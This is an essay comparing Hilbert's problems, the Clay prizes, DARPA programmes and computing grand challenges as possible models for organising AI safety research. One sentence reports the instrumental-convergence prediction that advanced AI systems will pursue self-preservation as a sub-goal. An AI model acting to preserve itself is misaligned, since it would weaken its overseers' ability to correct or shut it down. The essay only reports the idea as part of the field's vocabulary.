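# Problem lists and technology roadmaps in other sciences as models for AI safety

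## What problem lists and roadmaps are, and why AI safety looks to them

Problem lists and technology roadmaps help steer research that can't be produced on command. A mathematician might publish the questions he thinks matter most, a foundation might offer a million dollars for an answer, or an industry might write down what its factories must be able to do in fifteen years. The best-known example is the list of 23 open problems that the German mathematician David Hilbert published in 1900. People in many other fields have since wanted similar lists, including researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence.

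### The devices

Each device adds something to a bare question.

| Device | What it is | What it adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem list | A published set of open questions offered to a whole field | Attention |
| Prize | A reward fixed in advance for whoever solves a stated problem, payable only on success | Money at the end |
| Decadal survey | A community report, made about every ten years, that ranks a field's projects for its funders | Order |
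| Roadmap | A dated sequence of technical targets that many organisations plan against | Dates |
| Grand challenge | A named obstacle that a funder invites anyone to propose ways of overcoming | Money at the start, and newcomers |
| Programme | A funded group of projects that one official designs and oversees | The power to stop |
| Mission | A funded programme with one stated goal and usually a deadline | Money and a date under one authority |

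A problem list takes few resources to produce, and nobody is obliged to follow it. It works only if researchers read it and change what they plan to do next. A prize does not compensate solvers for failed attempts, and it needs a judge to decide whether a submitted answer solves the problem as stated. A decadal survey is useful mostly for what it ranks low, because a funder with money for one telescope needs to know which of the others astronomers would give up.

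A roadmap's dates matter most where many firms depend on one another. The American chip industry's trade association started a roadmap committee in 1992, and its international successor forecast the technologies the industry should develop up to 15 years ahead, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Issue of ITRS*. A company that makes one machine for the production line can then aim to have it ready in the same year as everyone else's. A programme relies instead on one person's decisions. At DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, a programme manager on a fixed term picks the teams and can end their funding. DARPA's *Math + AI = Tomorrow's breakthroughs* (2025) asked for proposals towards a single goal, an AI "coauthor" that would speed up mathematics.

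In practice, people mix these approaches and use their names loosely. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) offers "a new roadmap" that is really a list of four problems: making systems withstand hazards, spotting hazards, steering systems, and reducing the dangers of deployment. AI2050, a philanthropic initiative, started from a list of problems and added funding. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) reviews the initiative's ten problems and puts Eric and Wendy Schmidt's commitment at $125 million over five years. It is worth checking whether anything called a roadmap has dates and people who plan by them, since some are only lists.

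### AI safety as a young field

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. They sort the work into three kinds. Some researchers work without experiments, classifying possible harms or arguing about how future systems might behave. Others study existing systems by testing what they can do, attacking them as a malicious user would, or tracing the computations inside them (interpretability). A third group tries to change the systems, for instance by filtering their training text, and looks for ways people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. In one proposal, called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, on the theory that a person who could not have found the right answer may still be able to tell which side defended its answer successfully.

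Even the definition of AI safety is in dispute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report "no consensus" on what makes a topic part of the field. They defend their own definition because, they say, many people in the field act on a narrower one, which covers catastrophic risks from future systems and treats bias and privacy as marginal.

The methods vary at least as much. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by the group Arb Research, covers only technical work against large unintended harms from future systems, yet it contains some 800 links. Its dozens of research agendas range from filtering training data to the mathematics of idealised agents, and several rest on assumptions that other researchers reject. Its compilers spent about two hours on each entry, and one reader found apparently invented paper titles in one section, so its details need checking, but the variety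 of approaches is clear.

AI safety also has no agreed measure of success. AI researchers usually track progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found significant shortcomings, some technical and some in how much can be learned from the tests about harm in the world. CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* relays that report's finding that evaluations before deployment do not always predict how a system behaves in real use. Engineers can measure whether a chip meets its target dimensions, and mathematicians can check a proof, but a safety researcher whose method passes every available test may still not know whether the problem remains.

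AI safety has many problem statements, but few are settled. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues set the field's early technical agenda. The newest international list, Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, appeared in July 2026 and divides risk assessment alone into five areas. On the companion website of the Arb Research survey, also called *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025*, the compilers match research agendas to a set of core problems that they label "noncanonical" and adapted from one researcher's 2023 list. When someone on the forum LessWrong asked for people's own lists, in *What's in your list of unsolved problems in AI alignment?*, one contributor replied with questions about how agents work in general. Someone objected that one of those questions was ill-posed,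 a complaint mathematicians seldom make about the Riemann hypothesis.

Two surveys suggest where the disagreement lies. In *Expert Survey* (2025), specialists' ratings of research areas in AI reliability and security varied most for work on building safety mechanisms and less for work on evaluating risks. AI experts outside the specialism are often unfamiliar with its vocabulary. Of the 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the prediction that advanced systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The 21% figure dates from early 2025 or before and may well have risen since.

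*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) points out that effective and widely supported safety practices for new technologies have often taken many decades to mature. AI safety researchers doubt that they have decades, so they are bound to be interested in problem lists and roadmaps, which promise to organise a field quickly.

### Reaching for Hilbert

Others looking for direction have also turned to Hilbert's problems. In 2021 the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences gave ARIA, Britain's new agency for high-risk research, a list of 23 mathematical challenges to mark the agency's launch. The institute chose the number in advance because Hilbert had 23 (London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, *23 mathematical challenges*). According to The Times' *23 Mathematical Challenges* (2021), it wrote to 23 leading researchers, held a one-day symposium and collected more than 100 suggestions.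 It then narrowed them down by three criteria: a problem should be fruitful even if nobody solves it, the list should balance concrete problems against loosely posed ones, and it should cover the whole range of the mathematical sciences. The list includes the Riemann hypothesis, a theory of free will and a theory of immortality. The institute offered it to ARIA as a "roadmap", though it included no dates or funding.

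The philosopher William MacAskill wanted a list like Hilbert's for ethics. He argued that graduate students often have no idea what to write a thesis on, so they choose whatever they did in coursework or whatever is fashionable, whereas anyone who worked on one of Hilbert's problems was plainly doing respectable mathematics. After brief conversations with a few colleagues, he drew up a practical list, with questions such as which political policies have the most leverage, and a theoretical one, with questions such as how to value future people against present ones. He chose problems that seemed soluble and whose answers, if people took them seriously, would most change how the world is run. This gives a clear test of importance, but it leaves open how anybody would know that a question about the value of future people had been answered.

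The appeal of problem lists in AI safety goes back to the field's early days on LessWrong. *Open Problems*, a post there, called for a public list of problems in "Friendly AI", then the name for AI that is safe and beneficial. It cited Hilbert and the mathematician and physicist Henri Poincaré, whose book set out three unsolved problems that Albert Einstein resolved in 1905. The post argued that defining a problem is the first step to solving it, that publishing the definition brings it to people who might make progress, and that adding a reward draws them away from what they would otherwise be doing.

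Two objections in the comments are still persuasive. One reader thought the idea was odd for a dangerous technology, since the Manhattan Project would never have published the questions whose answers would let someone build a nuclear bomb. The author replied that he hoped to publish only problem definitions that reduced the risk, and admitted he had no fuller answer yet. Another reader pointed out that there were several possible routes to safe AI, each with its own open problems, so a list might commit its readers to one of them without their noticing.

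*Challenges for artificial cognitive systems* (2025) rejects a Hilbert-style problem list for the study of cognition because cognition needs an integrated approach, and a list lets researchers work on one problem and ignore the rest. It also rejects contests such as DARPA's race for driverless vehicles, because a team can succeed with tricks specific to the task and learn little about why they worked. Both objections apply to AI safety with little change. For example, a method that makes one model pass one test might be such a trick.

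### How to judge a precedent

Hilbert's famous list is unrepresentative, because most problem lists are forgotten. In 2002 the Computing Research Association, which represents North American computer science, gathered leading figures in the field and produced five grand challenges, among them "Systems you can count on" and "Conquering complexity". In *The Imperative for Grand Challenges in Computing*, Regli, Rajaraman and colleagues (2026) call for new grand challenges but find progress on these five hard to assess, because most lack specifics and metrics and at least two have entirely subjective aims. Helbing's *Accelerating Scientific Discovery by Formulating Grand Scientific Challenges* (2012), which took Hilbert as its model for the social sciences, is now rarely cited as a turning point. It listed 63 items, many of them several questions long, and Helbing conceded that many would have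 no exact answer and some perhaps no solution.

In September 2007, DARPA also issued a solicitation (DARPA, 2007) for work on 23 mathematical challenges, with the aim of "dramatically revolutionizing mathematics" (quoted in Government Executive's *Contracting for Mathematical Genius*, 2008). Corfield's *Challenges for the Future* (2007) compared them with Hilbert's stated preference for problems "as definite and special as possible" and found them generally open-ended. *Contrasting Hilbert and DARPA* makes the same comparison and adds that the link to DARPA's list no longer works.

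Anyone who studies only the lists that are still remembered is likely to copy the wrong features. Hilbert's list had 23 problems, and that number is its easiest feature to imitate and surely the least likely to have mattered. Definite wording is a better candidate, but showing that it mattered would require knowing how many definitely worded lists were forgotten, and forgotten lists are hard to count.

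A second difficulty is that the problems on a list might have been solved anyway. A list or roadmap should be judged by its counterfactual effect, the difference it made compared with what researchers would have done without it, and counting solved problems does not measure this. People list problems that already look important and within reach, and such problems attract work whether or not anybody lists them. The Riemann hypothesis appears on Hilbert's list, the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list, the Clay Mathematics Institute's 2000 list of million-dollar prize problems, DARPA's list and the London Institute's list. A proof would count as a success for all five lists, but each would deserve at most a small part of the credit. A list may also bring a solution forward by, say, ten years. Its effect can even be negative if it draws able people away from something better that its author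 did not think of.

The author's reputation also makes it hard to tell how much a problem list itself achieved. Poincaré had an enormous reputation, and the three puzzles in his book came from experiments that physicists already knew about. Einstein may have chosen his problems because of the book, or a capable young physicist might have met the same puzzles elsewhere within a year or two. MacAskill's remark about respectability is ambiguous in the same way. If the respectability came from Hilbert's name, the same list from a lesser mathematician would have conferred none, and neither would a list in another field that copied only the format.

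Four questions help to keep these difficulties in view, and they apply to every case that follows:

1. Who chose the problems?
2. How did anyone recognise success?
3. What happened when the plan was wrong?
4. What was the counterfactual effect?

One precedent close to AI safety is the Computing Research Association's second conference, held in November 2003 on trustworthy computing. Twenty years later, the organisers invited the original participants to review the results. *Grand Challenges in Trustworthy Computing at 20* (DeMillo and Spafford, 2025) reports their conclusions.

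The organisers picked 50 experts in security, privacy and networking based on short vision statements. The experts argued for several days in a secluded venue and settled on four challenges. One was to eradicate widespread viruses, spam and denial-of-service attacks (which knock a service offline by flooding it with traffic) within a decade. Another was to measure risk in information systems as rigorously as banks measure financial risk, also within ten years.

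Every challenge was supposed to have a success criterion, a time frame and a deliverable solution, but this precision did not prevent failures. One version of the second challenge called for an electronic system that would tabulate a national election with 100% accuracy by November 2008. Anyone could check whether this target was met, but it did not suit American elections, which consist of many thousands of separate contests under incompatible local rules. The risk challenge failed for a different reason. Some participants came to think that no common unit of risk may exist, because "risk" means such different things to a retailer and to an army.

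The plan was wrong about much else. The group had estimated the total cost at $400–600 million over ten years. It had assumed the first challenge would take five years and $600 million, which DeMillo and Spafford now call a woeful underestimate. The group did not foresee how cheap mobile devices would affect security, and nobody had imagined cryptocurrency, which now underpins online extortion. Attackers also adapted. At the online review in 2023, a decade after the ten-year deadlines had passed, many participants said that none of the challenges had been met, although others pointed to real gains, such as designs that keep a system secure when some of its parts are compromised.

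DeMillo and Spafford say they cannot tell exactly how much influence the 2003 meeting had. They believe it shaped the American research agenda, and they name three later documents it influenced: a report to the president, a list of hard problems in security and a National Academies study. People from the meeting helped produce all three. The meeting's list may have persuaded people who worked on those documents, or the same experts may have gone on arguing for what they already believed.

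## How Hilbert chose and worded his problems

Hilbert chose his subject with the help of a friend, the mathematician Hermann Minkowski. He was due to address the second International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris in August 1900, and by December 1899 he was asking Minkowski for advice. Minkowski told him that the most alluring choice would be to describe the problems mathematicians should turn to in the future. With that subject, he wrote in a letter quoted by the historian Jeremy Gray, "you might conceivably have people talking about your speech even decades from now".

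Hilbert chose the problems himself in a few months, after consulting two friends. Grattan-Guinness (2000), in *A Sideways Look at Hilbert's Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, reconstructs the timetable from letters. Hilbert also consulted his friend Adolf Hurwitz in March, but he apparently did not start writing until May or June and so missed the Congress programme. By mid-July the Göttingen Academy of Sciences, of which he was a member, had the text in proof, very likely without refereeing it. On the morning of 8 August 1900 he spoke at the Sorbonne, in the Congress's section on bibliography and history, and gave the audience a French translation. He had time for only ten problems. The Academy printed all 23 later that year, and Mary Newson's English translation appeared in the Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society in 1902.

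The first reactions to Hilbert's lecture were muted. The organisers had expected 1,000 people and got 250, according to the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026). Charlotte Angas Scott, who reported on the meeting for the Bulletin, called the discussion after the talk "desultory". The Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano remarked that his colleagues had already essentially solved the second problem, and a German mathematician made a point about numerical methods. Two weeks later, Hilbert described the Congress in a letter to Hurwitz without mentioning his own lecture. The main reviewing journal listed only twenty problems because its reviewer missed three titles when copying them out. But the Congress's editors soon saw that the lecture mattered and printed the full version beside the plenary talks.

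### Hilbert's tests of a good problem

Hilbert (1900), in *Mathematical Problems*, explained what makes a problem good before he named any. He thought a problem should be clear, and cited an old French mathematician's rule that a theory is complete only when you can explain it to the first man you meet in the street. He demanded this clarity even more of problems than of theories. A problem should be difficult enough to entice people, but not so inaccessible as to "mock at our efforts". It should also be "a guide post on the mazy paths to hidden truths", leading people who work on it to discover more than the answer.

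His examples show that he cared most about these further discoveries. Fermat had claimed that the equation xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Hilbert called this a very special and apparently unimportant problem. But while trying to prove Fermat's claim, Ernst Kummer introduced what he called ideal numbers, which led to a law that was central to number theory by 1900. The three-body problem (how three objects move when each pulls on the others) had also led Poincaré to methods that astronomers were using.

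These tests are hard to apply in advance. Hilbert admitted that judging a problem's value beforehand is "difficult and often impossible", because the value depends on what science eventually gains from it. People also misjudge difficulty. Clarity is the easiest to check, and several of his own problems fail that test. For example, a layperson would need several years of study to understand the twelfth, which asks for an extension of a theorem of Kronecker's about abelian number fields.

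Hilbert was stricter about solutions than about problems. He required a solver to establish the answer in a finite number of steps, from a finite number of exactly formulated hypotheses implied in the statement of the problem. He also counted a proof of impossibility as a solution. His example was perpetual motion. After inventors had failed to build such a machine, physicists asked what must be true of nature if it is impossible, and so arrived at the conservation of energy. Hilbert said that there is no *ignorabimus* (Latin for "we shall not know") in mathematics. He was convinced that every definite mathematical problem must end in an answer or a proof of impossibility, though he conceded that nobody had proved this.

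### Precise questions

The third problem, on the volumes of pyramids, came closest to his standards. You can always cut a polygon into pieces and reassemble them into any other polygon of equal area. For solids, Euclid's theorem that triangular pyramids of equal base and height have equal volumes seemed to need an argument with infinitely many steps, which Gauss had regretted. Hilbert suspected that no simple cutting argument could replace it, and he said that to prove this, someone had to find two such pyramids that could not be cut into matching pieces, even after adding matching pieces to both.

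His student Max Dehn proved it in 1900, before the lecture was in print, making it the first of the problems to be solved. Scientific American's *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* notes that someone had already solved it before Hilbert posed it but hadn't published the solution. The problem would probably have been solved soon without the list, since Dehn needed only months and the proof worked the way Hilbert had predicted.

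The seventh problem was equally precise and much harder. Hilbert wanted a proof that powers such as 2^√2 are transcendental, meaning that they solve no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. He expected a proof to need "entirely new methods". Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider found proofs independently in 1934. The timing may mean that the problem had become solvable with the methods of the time, or that Hilbert had drawn both men to it.

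Hilbert often wrote his expected answer into the question, and he was often wrong. His fourteenth problem asked for a proof that certain algebraic systems always have a finite set of building blocks, but Masayoshi Nagata found one that does not in the late 1950s. His twenty-first asked for a proof that a particular kind of differential equation always exists, for any choice of the points where its solutions break down and of how the solutions change along a path around each point. Josip Plemelj published what mathematicians took for a proof in 1908, but Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1990. Hilbert had worded the question clearly enough to allow a definite answer, but mathematicians accepted the wrong one for about eighty years because they had not caught the error in the proof.

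Whether Hilbert's thirteenth problem has been solved depends on the word "continuous". The problem concerns equations of the seventh degree, whose solutions vary with three coefficients once the equation is in a standard form. Hilbert thought these solutions probably could not be built by combining functions of only two variables, and he asked for a proof that continuous functions would not suffice. In 1957 Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold showed that they do suffice, for any continuous function of any number of variables. The question is still open if only better-behaved functions are allowed, and some mathematicians now think this harder version is closer to what Hilbert was after, so his wording, though exact, may have specified the wrong problem.

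### Questions that lacked a definition

Hilbert stated his tenth problem in one sentence. He asked for a process that could take any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, in any number of unknowns, and determine in a finite number of operations whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A solution to x² + y² = 5 is easy to find by hand (x = 1, y = 2), but he wanted one method for all such equations.

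If such a method had existed, Hilbert's wording would have been good enough, because other mathematicians would have recognised it as a process and checked that it worked. But a proof that no method exists has to rule out every possible process, including those nobody has thought of, so it needs an exact definition of a process. Hilbert did not give one, and nobody else had done so by 1900. Logicians, including Alan Turing, worked out exact definitions of an algorithm in the 1930s. In 1970 the Soviet mathematician Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no algorithm can do what Hilbert asked.

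Hilbert's tenth problem is probably the best example of a sharp question with a hidden gap. Mathematicians could not answer "no" until they had a formal definition of an algorithm, which Hilbert lacked. Crediting the problem with that definition would be too generous, because logicians had other reasons to want one.

The first problem contains a similar gap. Georg Cantor had shown that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, though both are infinite. Hilbert asked for a proof of Cantor's conjecture that no infinite set of real numbers has a size in between (the continuum hypothesis). He did not state any axioms for sets, although his own rule was that a solution must start from exactly formulated hypotheses. After mathematicians had agreed on standard axioms, Kurt Gödel showed around 1940 that the conjecture cannot be disproved from them, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that it cannot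 be proved from them either.

By Hilbert's standard, this might count as a solution, because it is a proof of impossibility under given hypotheses. Many set theorists are not satisfied, because the hypotheses came later and could be added to. Gödel thought the conjecture was false and looked for better axioms that would disprove it. David Aspero and Ralf Schindler were due to lecture on the search for such axioms at the 2026 Congress in Philadelphia.

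In his second problem, Hilbert asked for a proof that the axioms of arithmetic never lead to a contradiction, and he was "convinced" that a direct proof must be possible. Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent, explicitly stated set of axioms rich enough for basic arithmetic settles every arithmetical question, and that nobody can prove such a set consistent from those axioms alone. Mathematicians still disagree about whether Gödel's results resolve the second problem. The results much more clearly damaged Hilbert's larger hope that the right axioms would make all of mathematics knowable.

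### Open-ended problems

Corfield used Hilbert's remark about posing problems "as definite and special as possible" against DARPA's list. Hilbert made the remark at the start of his twenty-third problem, which doesn't follow that rule. The problem, "Further development of the methods of the calculus of variations", concerns the branch of mathematics that finds the best curve or shape for a purpose, such as the slope that gets a marble to the bottom soonest. Hilbert thought the branch deserved more appreciation and blamed its neglect partly on a lack of good modern textbooks. His problem promotes the field, and nobody could ever declare it solved.

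The branch grew quickly in the following decades, and *Hilbert Walked so the Clay Mathematics Institute Could Run* gives Hilbert's challenge part of the credit. But Hilbert also helped develop the branch himself, so it is hard to separate the effect of his challenge from the effect of his research.

The fourth problem, on geometries in which a straight line is the shortest distance between two points although other familiar rules fail, has had less influence. Mathematicians have solved versions of it, and many now consider the original too vague to have a clear resolution. Hilbert's statement of the twelfth problem, on number fields, contained mistakes that probably delayed progress, according to the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026). The problem still helped give rise to class field theory, a branch of number theory, and Hilbert seems to have been right to call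 it one of the most profound and far-reaching problems in the theory of numbers and functions.

In an interview for *Hilbert's 23 Problems at ICM 2026*, Gray defends the loosely worded problems as "vague for a purpose", because they leave mathematicians room to interpret them. This is at best half convincing. Hilbert wrote in a hurry, which may explain some of the vagueness. It can still have been useful, since a researcher who has to work out what a question ought to mean may find a better one.

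### The sixth problem and the motion of fluids

Hilbert titled his sixth problem "Mathematical treatment of the axioms of physics". Taken literally, the title covers most of mathematical physics, including relativity and quantum theory, which did not exist yet. In the text, Hilbert singled out two subjects, probability and mechanics. Kolmogorov gave probability its axioms in the 1930s. For mechanics, Hilbert pointed to the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's work and asked mathematicians to rigorously develop the "limiting processes" that lead from atoms to the laws of continuous matter.

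Physicists describe a gas at three scales. At the smallest, particles move and collide according to Newton's laws. In the middle, Boltzmann's equation of 1872 gives the proportion of particles in each place with each velocity. At the largest, equations such as Euler's and Navier–Stokes describe the gas as a smoothly flowing fluid. Hilbert wanted mathematicians to show that the large-scale laws follow from the small-scale ones.

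Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), in *Hilbert's sixth problem*, did this for one kind of gas. They start with N hard spheres of diameter ε, which bounce off one another without losing energy. They then take two limits:

1. N grows and ε shrinks, while Nε² (in three dimensions) stays equal to a constant α, the collision rate. The statistics of the spheres then approach a solution of Boltzmann's equation.
2. α grows without bound. The solutions of Boltzmann's equation then approach those of the fluid equations.

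Harold Grad introduced the condition on Nε². Deng and colleagues and Kenig (2026), in *On particles and waves*, both point out that nobody could state the first step as a definite mathematical question until Grad specified how N and ε should be related. Hilbert was therefore asking mathematicians to formulate a question as well as answer it.

The first limit was harder. Boltzmann's reasoning requires particles that are about to collide to be statistically independent, but two particles that have already collided are not quite independent. In 1975 Oscar Lanford completed the derivation for short times, before repeat collisions matter. But deriving the fluid equations requires following the (rescaled) Boltzmann equation for a time that grows with α. Deng and colleagues analysed the possible histories of collisions and showed that repeat collisions have a negligible effect on the statistics.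 They first did this in unbounded space, where the particles eventually fly apart. In a finite box the particles can keep colliding indefinitely, so the 2025 paper needed a new algorithm for sorting the histories.

Deng received a Fields Medal in July 2026. The citation, quoted in the Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to 4 of World’s Top Mathematicians* (2026), credits him with deriving Boltzmann's equation "for rarefied gases".

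That restriction is the main point of dispute. Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, argues that the sixth problem remains open. The share of space that the spheres fill is proportional to Nε³, which equals αε, so it shrinks to zero as ε does. Raising the collision rate afterwards makes the particles collide more often without packing them together, so the result covers thin gases but not liquids, whose behaviour depends on density. Gao also claims that the derivation is circular, because the particles stop being independent in a dense fluid.

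The charge of circularity looks mistaken. Deng and colleagues never let the gas become dense, and they assume independence only at the start, then prove that it persists. The objection about scope is correct, though. Kenig, whose paper is a tribute to Deng, also describes the result as limited to a rarefied gas of hard spheres. He adds that mathematicians have made progress on going directly from particles to fluids, without Boltzmann's equation, only by adding assumptions such as artificial random forces.

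Whether Hilbert's sixth problem is solved depends on which of his phrases one takes to be the question, so some mathematicians can celebrate a solution while others call the problem open without contradicting one another. Hilbert mentioned Boltzmann's work and the kinetic theory of gases, and that part now has a good answer. He also wrote of "the laws of motion of continua", which should include water as well as gases. The problem's title refers to the axioms of physics, which nobody expects to finish.

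### Where the list stands

*Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* gives the status of each problem in June 2026, which comes to the following tally:

| Status | Problems |
| --- | --- |
| Resolved | 3, 7, 10, 14, 17, 18, 21 |
| Resolved for some cases | 5, 6, 11, 13, 22 |
| "It's complicated" | 1, 2, 9, 15, 19, 20, 23 |
| Unresolved | 8, 12, 16 |
| Too vague | 4 |

Only seven of Hilbert's 23 problems are plainly resolved after 126 years. In three of those seven (the tenth, fourteenth and twenty-first), Hilbert had told mathematicians to produce something that turned out not to exist. The eighth includes the Riemann hypothesis and other questions about prime numbers. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that a mathematician working with an AI system released a proof of the hypothesis in November 2026, but this does not resolve the other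 questions.

Judgements about whether a problem is solved also change without any new theorem. In 2020 the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert's Problems*, an earlier version of the tally, marked the eleventh and twenty-second problems as unresolved. The 2026 version counts both as resolved for some cases, based mostly on work that is decades old. Even the question of how to stack spheres most densely, a fully definite part of the eighteenth problem, took time to settle. Thomas Hales presented a proof in 1998, and complete formal verification took roughly another two decades.

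### Did the list shape mathematics?

People usually cite the list's prestige as evidence of its influence. Hermann Weyl, a leading mathematician and Hilbert's student, said that solving one of the problems put a person in the "honors class". Benjamin Yandell used the phrase as the title of his 2002 history of the problems and their solvers, which Grattan-Guinness (2004) reviewed in *Benjamin H. Yandell, The Honors Class*. In 1974 the American Mathematical Society held a symposium on mathematics that arose from the problems, and Felix Browder edited the 600-page proceedings, published in 1976. Soviet mathematicians had already produced their own survey.

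This shows that mathematicians noticed the list and honoured people who solved its problems. It is weaker evidence that the list changed what mathematicians discovered. The premise of a symposium on developments that arose from Hilbert's problems is that they did arise from them, and a history of the solvers leaves out people who did equally important work on something else.

Grattan-Guinness thinks the list's glamour has kept people from noticing how much it left out. Hilbert omitted electromagnetism, then a major area of mathematical research, and said little about applied mathematics. He largely missed the achievements of the Italian geometers, apparently because he had trouble reading Italian. He discussed Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem as examples of good problems, but put neither on the list. Grattan-Guinness excuses some gaps, such as matrix theory and mathematical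 statistics, because few mathematicians in 1900 recognised these as subjects. He finds it odder that Hilbert included nothing on what became functional analysis, which Hilbert worked on intensively a few years later.

He also quotes Otto Blumenthal, Hilbert's first doctoral student, who judged that few of the problems came from the general state of mathematics or from other people's research. On this view the list mostly reflected Hilbert's own interests. Poincaré, the other leading mathematician of the time, did not mention any of the problems in his 1908 lecture on the future of mathematics. In 1907 he proved a theorem that resolves one version of the twenty-second, but that problem had grown out of his own earlier work, and Grattan-Guinness finds that Poincaré never explicitly took up a problem from the list.

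Hilbert did not give Fermat's claim a number, yet mathematicians kept working on it until Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, so a famous problem did not need a place on Hilbert's list to attract work. A place on the list may have mattered more for an obscure problem such as Nagata's.

A rival explanation is that the list succeeded because of Hilbert's position. He was 38, already one of the most respected mathematicians of his generation, and taught at Göttingen, then the world's leading department. Gray says in the interview that "it's not just the problems, it's the place and the person". The publisher's summary of Gray and Rowe's *The Hilbert Challenge* similarly credits Hilbert's rare combination of technical power and a vision of where mathematics was going. The book review *The Sayings of the Fathers* quotes Michael Atiyah, who thought that Hilbert's own work had much more influence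 than the problems did. In the same review, Arnold called the influence of Poincaré and Weyl "much deeper". Arnold had helped to solve the thirteenth problem, so he had no obvious reason to play the list down.

Some of this explanation is surely right, but it is less plausible that Hilbert simply set his students to work on the list. According to a Mathematical Association of America book review, he was restrained about suggesting the problems to them. If his position mattered, it was probably because people elsewhere read the list and wanted his approval or that of his admirers.

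### What the wording could and could not do

The wording of Hilbert's 23 problems explains some of the difference in how they fared. His reputation cannot explain it, because all of them had the same author and university behind them. Gelfond, Nagata and Matiyasevich worked decades later in other countries, and each could tell from the printed text what he had to prove, without needing Göttingen to explain the question or approve the answer. The main advantage of a precise problem is that people can settle it independently in this way, even when the answer is "no", which a funder or the list's author might not want to hear.

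But a precise problem was not necessarily important. The pyramid problem was as well defined as any on the list, yet Dehn's quick solution led to much less new mathematics than the badly stated twelfth problem did. Mathematicians also could not tell from a problem's precision whether it used the right concept, as the word "continuous" shows.

Hilbert's vague problems depended on later work. The sixth led to theorems because Kolmogorov and Grad, among others, replaced parts of it with questions that could be answered. The problem on the calculus of variations had Hilbert himself and a community of researchers who already had methods. The fourth had neither a generally accepted restatement nor a community of that size, and few people outside geometry have heard of it. An author who poses a vague problem relies on someone doing this further work, and Hilbert, with his standing and one of the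 world's best departments around him, had a better chance of that than almost anyone who has copied him.

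## How prizes reward solutions, from Smale's problems to the Millennium Prizes

In 1998 the American mathematician Stephen Smale published 18 problems for the coming century and offered no money for solving them. Two years later the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation set up by the businessman Landon Clay, offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems. The two lists share four problems, but because the Clay Institute would have to judge solutions and pay for them, it defined its problems and procedure more carefully than Hilbert or Smale needed to.

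### Two lists for a new century

Smale was answering Vladimir Arnold, who had asked several mathematicians, on behalf of the International Mathematical Union, to propose problems for the twenty-first century as Hilbert had for the twentieth. Smale wanted problems with simple statements, preferably precise enough to have a yes-or-no answer. He also wanted to know each problem personally and to believe that even partial results would matter to mathematics. Hilbert's criteria were much the same, except that he did not ask for personal knowledge of the problems.

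Like Hilbert, Smale broke his own rule about precision. His eighth problem asks for a better treatment of change over time in economic theory, and his eighteenth asks for the limits of intelligence, both human and artificial. A list without prize money can include such questions because nobody has to rule on the answers. Other problems are precise, such as the fourteenth, which asks whether a famous simplified model of the weather is as chaotic as computer pictures suggest. By 1999 Warwick Tucker had proved, without a prize, that it is, using a computer to keep track of every rounding error.

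The Clay Institute's seven problems are all ones that mathematicians had long failed to solve:

| Problem | Roughly what it asks | Also on Smale's list? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do the zeros of a certain function, which govern how prime numbers are spread out, lie where Riemann predicted? | Yes |
| Poincaré conjecture | Is the sphere the only closed three-dimensional space in which every loop shrinks to a point? | Yes |
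| P versus NP | If a computer can check an answer quickly, can it also find one quickly? | Yes |
| Navier–Stokes | Can the standard equations for a smoothly moving fluid break down? | Yes |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | Can a related function reveal how many rational solutions certain cubic equations have? | No |
| Hodge conjecture | Do certain features of shapes defined by polynomials always come from smaller shapes of the same kind? | No |
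| Yang–Mills | Do the equations behind nuclear forces define a sound quantum theory, and does its lightest particle have mass? | No |

### From official statement to award

The Clay Institute wanted the prizes to do more than pay solvers. In its Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) it named three purposes: to show the public that mathematics still has important open problems, to emphasise the value of working on the hardest ones, and to recognise historic achievements. The rules for an award are slow by design:

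1. A specialist writes an official statement of the problem. Charles Fefferman wrote the one for Navier–Stokes, for example.
2. The solver publishes a solution in a qualifying outlet. The institute does not accept solutions sent to it directly.
3. At least two years pass after publication.
4. Mathematicians in general come to accept the solution.
5. The institute's scientific advisers decide whether to consider the case. If they do, they consult outside experts, work out who deserves the credit and recommend an award to the directors.

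International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* summarises the conditions on publication, waiting and acceptance in the same way. The rules also cover what happens when the expected answer is wrong, which Hilbert left unsettled. A solver can win with either answer to P versus NP or Navier–Stokes, but a counterexample to any of the other problems wins only if it effectively resolves the problem. Someone who only exposes an error in the wording may get a small prize from other funds, and the advisers can then revise the question.

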